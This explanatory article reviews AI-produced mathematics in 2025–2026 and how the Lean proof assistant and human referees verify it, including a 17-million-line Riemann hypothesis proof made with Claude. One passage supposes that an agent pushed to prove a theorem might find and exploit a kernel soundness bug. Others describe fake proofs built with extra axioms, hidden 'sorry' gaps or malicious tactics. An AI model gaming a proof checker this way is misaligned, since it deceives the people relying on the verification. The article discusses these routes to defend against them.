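In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

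The confusion arose because a database can list a problem as open when a paper that few people have read already solves it. Finding such a paper is useful because it saves others from working on the problem, but it doesn't show that a model can prove anything new.

A proof is harder to classify when a model wrote it itself but someone had already solved the problem. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalized them in Lean. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether it is the first or whether the model had seen the earlier solution in its training data.

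Adamczewski and Bloom place AI solutions on a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Further along, it combines known results, which can amount to real research. They say it can be hard to judge where a solution belongs. Their test fixes the problems, budget and amount of human help in advance, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove this difficulty.

A solution to a special case can also be mistaken for a solution to the full problem. Liu asks researchers not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture when they have solved only a weak variant of it.

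### Counterexamples: the Jacobian conjecture

Of OpenAI's 372 results in October, 78 were counterexamples. The year's best-known counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture, shows what checking one involves.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. Here is one in two dimensions:

F(x, y) = (x + (x + y)², y − (x + y)²)

The Jacobian matrix of a map records how fast each output changes as each input changes. Its determinant is a single number calculated from the matrix, and it measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If we write s for x + y, the determinant for this map is

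(1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) − (2s)(−2s) = 1 − 4s² + 4s² = 1.

The terms containing x and y cancel, so the determinant is the same at every point. This map also has an inverse. If the map's outputs are u and v, then u + v = x + y, so x = u − (u + v)² and y = v + (u + v)².

The Jacobian conjecture states that a constant determinant always has this consequence:

*If F is a polynomial map from ℂⁿ to ℂⁿ and its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, then F has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.*

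Here ℂⁿ is the space of lists of n complex numbers. When the determinant isn't zero at a point, one can run the map backwards near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial formula runs the map backwards everywhere. A map that sends two different points to the same place has no inverse, so a counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two such points.

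The map that Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026, found with Claude Fable 5, acts on ℂ³ and has degree 7, meaning that no term multiplies more than seven variables together, counting repeats. To check it, one differentiates its three formulas with respect to each of the three variables, which gives nine polynomials of degree at most 6. Their determinant has degree at most 18, so it could contain up to 1,330 terms, and all but the constant must cancel. One then confirms that the map sends the two colliding points to the same output. The whole check is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra system can do it almost instantly.

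The same map also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which Liu says is the one experts mostly care about.

In August, Alpöge and two colleagues announced that a search with Claude had found Hadamard matrices of all 12 sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. These matrices are easy to check too. The smallest has 668 rows, so a program can check it by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. The results support the conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, but they don't prove it.

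### Constructions that need a proof

In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, in which he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a square grid gives many such pairs. If five grid steps count as one unit, a point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Larger grids can give each point more neighbours if the unit is a distance that arises in more ways. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The number of pairs would then grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

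OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture in May 2026 by constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The construction uses number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and an argument that goes back to work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single set of points could refute it. The disproof required a proof that the construction works for ever larger sets, which nine mathematicians verified and explained. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

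Exotic four-dimensional spheres need a proof for a different reason. The ordinary four-dimensional sphere consists of the points at distance 1 from a centre in five-dimensional space. An exotic one can be matched with it continuously, but not smoothly (without creases or corners). Anyone who constructs a candidate has to rule out every possible smooth match, and there are infinitely many. A standard approach is to find a quantity that every smooth match preserves and show that it differs between the two spaces. The smooth Poincaré conjecture states that no exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. John Milnor found in 1956 that the equivalent statement fails in seven dimensions, but the four-dimensional case stayed open until OpenAI's six papers of December 2026, which GeekRadar describes.

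### Proofs about infinitely many cases

The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture makes predictions about infinitely many number systems, so neither a counterexample nor a construction could prove it. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger systems. For instance, among numbers of the form a + b√−5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Each system has a finite class group, which measures how badly unique factorization fails.

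In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group appears. Roughly, groups with more symmetries should be rarer. If they are right, about 44% of the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture on 2 December 2026. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, and a computer checked the main theorems (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*). Because Pagano guided the work, the proof doesn't show what the agents could have done alone.

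### What remains open

Several of the most famous problems were still open in late November 2026. One was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to a November 2026 Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" part of the Yang–Mills problem were also open, though OpenAI had published partial results on the first two.

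AI can break records without settling the underlying question, as in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians study the points on it whose coordinates are fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve again at another such point. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others. A curve has infinitely many of these points exactly when its rank is at least 1.

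Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians can confirm a record by checking that the listed points lie on the curve and are independent. It is still an open question whether ranks have an upper limit, and such records cannot settle it.

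### Do agents only recombine known ideas?

The elliptic-curve records fit this description well, because Elkies supplied the technique. So does the discrete geometry problem in First Proof's June round, where three systems adapted a published proof.

The unit distance result is harder to describe as mere recombination. Its number theory was decades old, but nobody had used it to disprove the conjecture, and Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because its method is so novel. A good deal of human mathematics would also count as recombination if this result did.

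OpenAI's October release contains another case of this kind, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve result but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Even so, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the 7/8 bound a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

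The Jacobian counterexample is weaker evidence either way. The map was new and correct, but the model might have found it through a new idea or through a long search guided by known methods.

So agents can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, but they arguably haven't yet shown that they can invent the concepts and questions that open up a new area of mathematics. None of the tests above measures this, because people supplied all the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

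## How does Lean check a proof that no person has read?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, with only a four-page note to explain it. The next day, before anyone could have read the code, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. That confidence came mostly from running programs on the code. The most important is Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that accepts or rejects every proof.

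### Statements are types, proofs are terms

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. A false statement is a type with no terms. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that a term has the right type. Compilers for many programming languages do something similar when they stop a programmer from adding a number to a date.

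Here is a theorem stating that n + n is always even, with its proof:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every n there is a k such that n + n = 2 × k. The second line is the proof, which is a pair. The first half is a value for k, in this case n itself, and the second half is a proof that this value works. Lean's library has a theorem, Nat.two_mul, that 2 × n = n + n, and ".symm" swaps the two sides.

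The kernel puts n in place of k, so the equation to prove becomes n + n = 2 × n. It then works out the type of the second half of the pair, gets the same equation and accepts the theorem. If the first half were n + 1, the equation to prove would be n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The types would no longer match, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Most people use tactics, which are commands that search for a term, instead of writing the term by hand. Lean's website has a proof of Euler's four-square identity, an equation in eight variables, that uses only one tactic, "grind". A tactic can be long and full of mistakes without causing Lean to accept a wrong proof, because the kernel checks the term it produces. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) therefore describes the kernel as the "trusted computing base", the code that has to be right. The kernel also checks proofs written by an AI,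 so nobody has to trust the AI either.

### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Classical.choice*: one can pick an element from any type that has one.
- *Quot.sound*: if one sorts things into classes, related things end up in the same class.

Anyone can add another axiom, which makes it easy to cheat. For example, someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line.

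The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning and carries on, which lets people write the outline of a long argument first and fill in the steps later. The command "#print axioms" lists everything a theorem assumes, including anything assumed by the theorems it uses, and a "sorry" shows up in that list.

The axiom list matters because Lean's warnings can fail. In a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model for writing Lean, relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes inserted a "sorry" without a warning. The axiom list would have exposed those proofs.

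A second example comes from September 2026, when the security company Trail of Bits published a very short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for the same operation on a piece of text. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault. The fake proof used a feature that trusts the compiler, which adds a fourth axiom to the list. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used, but it doesn't affect his proof, because the axiom list for the Riemann hypothesis contains only the three standard axioms.

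### When the formal statement is the wrong one

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. This limitation is known as the problem of statement fidelity.

Division by zero is a simple way to get this wrong. A function in Lean has to have a value everywhere, so Lean sets x / 0 to 0. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because the rule that (a / b) × b = a only applies when b isn't 0. But it can change what a statement means. In ordinary mathematics no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, and yet Lean accepts this:

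```
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The proof takes x = 0. It is valid but shows nothing about reciprocals. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 makes the statement false, as it should be.

A careless statement of a famous problem could have an easy proof of the same kind. An AI system that tries thousands of approaches and stops at the first one Lean accepts may well find it.

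### Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis

The first theorem in Alpöge's release uses Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined well before he had a proof. The statement is one line of code:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, |
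| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The clause in the third row excludes the "trivial" zeros. The zeta function is 0 at every negative even number, so without it s = −2 would refute the hypothesis. The formula starts at −2 because n starts at 0.

The 1 / 2 in the last row means one half. Lean treats it as a real number because s.re is a real number. If it were a division of natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

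The clause s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value, because it grows without bound nearby. Lean still requires a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause study of the statement, traces that value to the construction, which subtracts 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this term is 1/0, which Lean sets to 0, leaving (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked the clause, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the leftover value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false merely because of Lean's convention for division by zero. Since the value isn't 0, the clause changes nothing, and Lean can prove that the versions with and without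 it are equivalent.

That leaves the name riemannZeta, which hides most of the work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe thousands of lines of code behind the definition and its main properties. Fortunately, a reader can be sure it is the right function without going through them. The zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. The sum doesn't converge in the strip where the interesting zeros are. But only one function agrees with the sum where it converges and is also differentiable at every complex number except 1. Mathlib has a proof that riemannZeta does the first and another that it does the second. Those two facts leave no other function it could be, apart from the odd value at 1.

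People who distrust the definition even so have another option. Robin's inequality states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ × n × log(log n).

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to obtain a Lean proof of Robin's inequality. This inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, though its statement involves neither complex numbers nor the zeta function.

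### What Alpöge released

The release consisted of 175,187 modules, each a single file of Lean code. Maier reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the code is about seven times the size of Mathlib and took 21 hours to build on a powerful rented machine. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the theory that the argument uses, much of which was not previously in Lean's library.

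*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the claim itself takes up only two files. One defines four statements, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's RiemannHypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 modules. One statement is the release's own wording of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean accepts as equivalent to Mathlib's. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed by the remainder they leave on division, such as 1 or 3 when divided by 4.

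The three statements about L-functions don't come from Mathlib, so someone needs to read them carefully. Artificial Wasteland found that the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" matters in two of them. Both statements correctly require a zero's real part to be strictly greater than 0. Some L-functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, and the statements would be false if they included those zeros. The results are also narrower than the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" might suggest, since mathematicians often use that name for broader families of functions.

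### The four criteria

Eight days before the release, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities worked through these questions for Alpöge's proof.

People have to judge whether the formal statement is correct, using the definitions on the previous pages. The communities relied on the earlier scrutiny of Mathlib's statement.

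Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files that the proof depends on with the official ones, and they matched byte for byte. This match rules out a doctored copy of Mathlib in which the zeta function is defined differently.

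**Does the code prove the right theorem?** A file can contain the words "theorem riemannHypothesis" and still prove something different, for instance by redefining a term. To detect this, someone other than the prover writes a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. A program then compares the challenge with the theorem in the submission, including the definitions each depends on. Two independent programs, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, found that the statements matched. Comparator was quite new, and when Rute called for tests of this kind in December 2025, he did not know whether anyone used it.

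The kernel checks whether the proof is valid, and several other programs do the same job. Sutherland's page lists their results for 20 November.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Every module, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
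| lean4lean | Every module, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |

No checker rejected the proof, but the version of con-leche that came with Lean produced no result because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The acceptance in the table comes from a newer version. Lean's own kernel can use only one thread on the exported proof, so that run was much slower. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that it was still running the next morning. The disagreement matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module.

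Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic result. But he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run. In a remark to Scientific American that Maier quotes, Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

### Why the checkers read an export

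Building a Lean project runs code that its author wrote. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) lists this among the risks of accepting work from other people's agents. Tactics are also programs, and a malicious one could interfere with Lean while it builds the proof. In the discussion that Rute began, Voss recalled that in 2023 Jannis Limperg had used this kind of programming to obtain a proof of a contradiction, which the axiom list did not reveal. Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check.

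Exporting the proof avoids these problems. After the build, a program writes every definition, statement and proof term to a file as plain data, which cannot run as code. For Alpöge's proof, the file was 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. A checker such as nanoda reads the file from the beginning and checks each term itself, so it doesn't matter what the original code did during the build. If that code had tampered with Lean to slip in a false theorem, the export would still lack a valid proof of that theorem.

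This argument initially had a gap, because someone had to run the untrusted build to make the export. Maier describes how a second build closed the gap. It ran in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and produced an identical export.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

Exporting a proof doesn't help if the checker has a bug. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as one that allows the kernel to accept proofs of false statements. Once the kernel accepts a single contradiction, every statement can be proved, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

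For years people found very few such bugs. One turned up in May 2025, while Mario Carneiro was writing lean4lean, a checker that he intends to prove correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. In August, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a post-mortem of one of these bugs.

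At the time, AI systems were starting to write proofs too long for anyone to read, and some people wondered whether an agent pushed to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug and exploit it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do this without being asked. He regards the worry as theoretical so far, but an agent that can find such bugs when asked could presumably also find them unasked.

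One response was to have many checkers. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and people who write checkers independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36. The protection is weaker if some of the checkers' designs were copied from the same source, or if all the checkers share a flaw in the rules of Lean's logic.

A verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, deals with both problems. Carneiro's lean4lean was still being developed into one, so in July Breitner started looking for a shortcut with Claude's help.

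The idea was to translate Lean into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each Lean expression stands for a set, and "this term has this type" becomes "this set is a member of that set". If two expressions are equal in Lean, their sets have to be equal too. In the standard translation, a contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of it would have to be a member of a set that has no members. If every step the checker takes agrees with this translation, it can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

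Breitner's first program wrote out a set-theoretic justification for each step as it checked a proof. It could process a good part of Mathlib, but writing out the justifications made it too slow to be practical, and he abandoned it. He reused part of that work, and by November he had con-leche, which relies on a general proof about the checker, made once in advance, so it doesn't have to produce a new justification for every proof it checks. On Alpöge's proof, it used about a tenth of the processor time that nanoda did. The communities' statement names a second checker, con-ron, that also comes with such a general proof.

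### What one still has to trust

Someone who accepts Alpöge's proof no longer has to trust Alpöge, Claude, Anthropic or Lean's tactics. A few things are left.

The first is reading the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis alone, a reader has to read the one-line definition and the facts that identify the zeta function. For all five theorems, Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines, including the list of axioms. These lines use names defined in Mathlib, and a reader has to trust or check those definitions too.

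Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory, known as ZFC, is consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. Most mathematicians who think about such things find the assumption harmless.

But two systems can be equally consistent and prove different theorems. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC plus the assertion that ZFC is inconsistent. This system is consistent if ZFC is, but its theorems aren't very persuasive. They therefore proved the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean if and only if it is provable in ZFC with the extra cardinals. So if Lean had a proof of the twin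 prime conjecture, a mathematician who accepts that set theory should accept the conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis requires even less, because we can trust a Lean proof of it if Lean's logic is consistent, without believing that inaccessible cardinals exist. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number would violate Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation would show it. Doing that calculation in Lean would prove that the inequality fails, contradicting the existing proof that it always holds, which can't happen if Lean's logic is consistent.

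We also have to trust the software and the machines it runs on, at least enough that one of the checkers works correctly. A soundness proof such as con-leche's covers the checker's source code, but the compiler that translates the code or the processor that runs it could still go wrong. Having a variety of checkers helps here too. Besides nanoda in Rust, Jay mentions one in C# and another in Java that accepted the whole proof, so compiler faults would have to affect several languages and make each checker accept the same false theorem.

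The program that writes the export has to be trusted only to translate the statement correctly. If it garbled the proof, the checkers would almost certainly reject the result, and if they accepted it, it would still be a valid proof of the statement in the file.

Together, these risks are far smaller than the risk of error in a long proof that two or three referees have read. A separate drawback is that Lean's check doesn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true.

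### What formalization costs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-documented example of how much work it takes to formalize a proof, because its proof was already known and the AI only had to translate it into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, containing 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses, and produced about six billion output tokens. This total is about 200,000 tokens per theorem. It is also nearly 200 times the number of tokens Claude used in its August search on the zeta function.

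Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper has 129 pages, so the formal version has about 100,000 lines per page of the original. Computer scientists call the ratio of formal to human length the de Bruijn factor. It is misleadingly high here because Wiles could cite centuries of published work, while the agents had to formalize whatever part of it Mathlib lacked.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could use the graph to decide what to prove next without remembering what the others were doing. The human in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon.

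Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, on a five-year grant. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled Anthropic's code and ran checks on it himself. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

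Smaller results cost much less to formalize. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A Lean proof can now come before the paper. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that researchers on the Navier–Stokes problem used their Lean proof as a time stamp.

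Length is also proving to be a temporary problem. Volunteers who tried to shrink Alpöge's proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a colleague of Alpöge's at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite he had made with other colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an ordinary computer with 12 cores can build it in an hour or two. A longer edition, with about 300,000 lines of code, includes explanations for human readers. Sutherland built and checked both. They rely on a newer version of Mathlib than the original does, and he noted that nobody had formally proved the definitions in the two versions equivalent.

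Cosme Llópez argues that checking what statements mean has not become easier at the same rate. The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem are unusual because many people have examined their statements in Mathlib. A typical research paper introduces its own definitions, and someone has to translate those into Lean as well.

In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. They built a system that translates theorems into Lean and checks its own translations for changes of meaning, then tested it on 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only 57% to 62% were faithful to the original. A proof of an unfaithful translation could still pass every kernel in the Arena. The system ran on two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the strongest models might do better.

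According to Cosme Llópez, the same problem affects OpenAI's October release, where some of the formal theorems appear to be weaker than those in the papers. Xena noted that by 12 November nobody had systematically run the four tests on the release's Lean code.

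## How are proofs written in ordinary mathematical language checked?

Most proofs are never translated into Lean code. Mathematicians write them in a mixture of formulas and a language such as English, and colleagues check them by reading. A referee often starts by testing the statement on cases where the answer is known, to see whether it could be true. The referee then looks for the step that overcomes what stopped earlier attempts, reads it line by line, and looks up the theorems it cites to check that their conditions hold. The routine parts get a quicker read.

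Readers sometimes miss errors, as they did in claimed proofs of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, but a good reader learns more from a proof than whether it is correct.

### What a reader learns

Lean can confirm Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which gives us one reliable fact. A person who reads the proof also learns a method for building a number that no prime on a given finite list divides. The method works on other problems with small changes.

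For example, suppose a list contains only primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, say 3, 7 and 11. Multiplying their product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives 923, which also leaves remainder 3. Any product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so 923 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. None of the listed primes divides 923, so that factor is new. (It is 71, because 923 = 13 × 71.) The same steps work for any finite list, so there are infinitely many primes of this kind.

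The reader can also see why the argument fails for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Two numbers that leave remainder 3 can have a product that leaves remainder 1, as in 3 × 7 = 21, so that case needs another idea.

Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem also has a duty to place the proof in the literature. At minimum, the author should say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, the next author to use it should explain it better. Liu thinks people who understand an AI's solution and help others understand it contribute more to human understanding than the people who used the AI to find it, and far more than those who built the AI.

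### The unit distance disproof

This kind of checking worked well for OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) points out that Thomas Bloom was one of them. Seven months earlier, Bloom had exposed OpenAI's mistaken claim about ten other Erdős problems, so his signature was more convincing than an assurance from the company.

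The check appeared quick to the public. In the week of the announcement, TensorFeed reported that the Fields medallist Tim Gowers and Will Sawin of Princeton had verified the disproof. Sawin had already improved the result by showing that the δ in its bound of n^(1+δ) pairs can be 0.014.

The exponent 0.014 is small. With n points, it guarantees that each point has, on average, about 2n^0.014 others at distance 1, and this average grows tenfold only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 10⁷¹. But an explicit value gives other mathematicians a specific bound to improve. By August, OpenAI reported that the disproof had inspired further work.

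Mathematicians took longer to absorb another AI proof. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is a consistent way to describe positions on it using complex numbers. The surface of an ordinary ball has one. On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that constructs such structures on the six-dimensional sphere. An internal version of Claude had produced the manuscript under his direction. One mathematician wrote a self-contained exposition, and another formalized the proof in Lean. Experts were still scrutinising it in November, according to Liu.

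Nine specialists is a lot of labour for one proof. OpenAI's October release would have needed about 6,500 places on teams of that size.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 manuscripts about 372 problems on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. They include manuscripts arguing that:

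- the plane needs at least six colours if points one unit apart must always have different colours,
- some shape in nine dimensions can't be cut into ten pieces that are all smaller across than the original,
- one can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n^(9/4) steps, where the school method takes about n³.

Another manuscript concerns polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2. In 62 pages, it argues that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the argument depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A referee would therefore have to check all three.

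The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying of one proof that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". Other mathematicians struggled to read the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, said a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems on the list. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put the paper "straight into the bin" because it was so unintelligible.

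OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the release's 719 manuscripts (42%) in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues apply the same percentage to the 372 problems, but the share of problems formalized could differ because a problem can have several manuscripts. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI corrected 14 more within days, bringing the share withdrawn or corrected to 2.4%. The true share with mistakes could be much higher, because few of the papers can have had a careful reader by then.

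### Outsiders take over the papers

Chen and colleagues counted 121 theoretical computer science problems in the release, 22 of which lacked a complete Lean proof. Their system, Turing Agent, used DeepSeek's models to complete three of these proofs, one of which required about a hundred auxiliary claims. Formalization also exposed gaps in the original proofs, and the system had to reconstruct the missing arguments.

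Turing Agent sometimes found an easier route than the original proof. For example, a proof may need a number at least as large as both A and B, neither of which is negative. If the proof uses the larger of the two, later steps have to treat two cases. The agent would choose A + B + 1, which is also large enough and avoids the separate cases.

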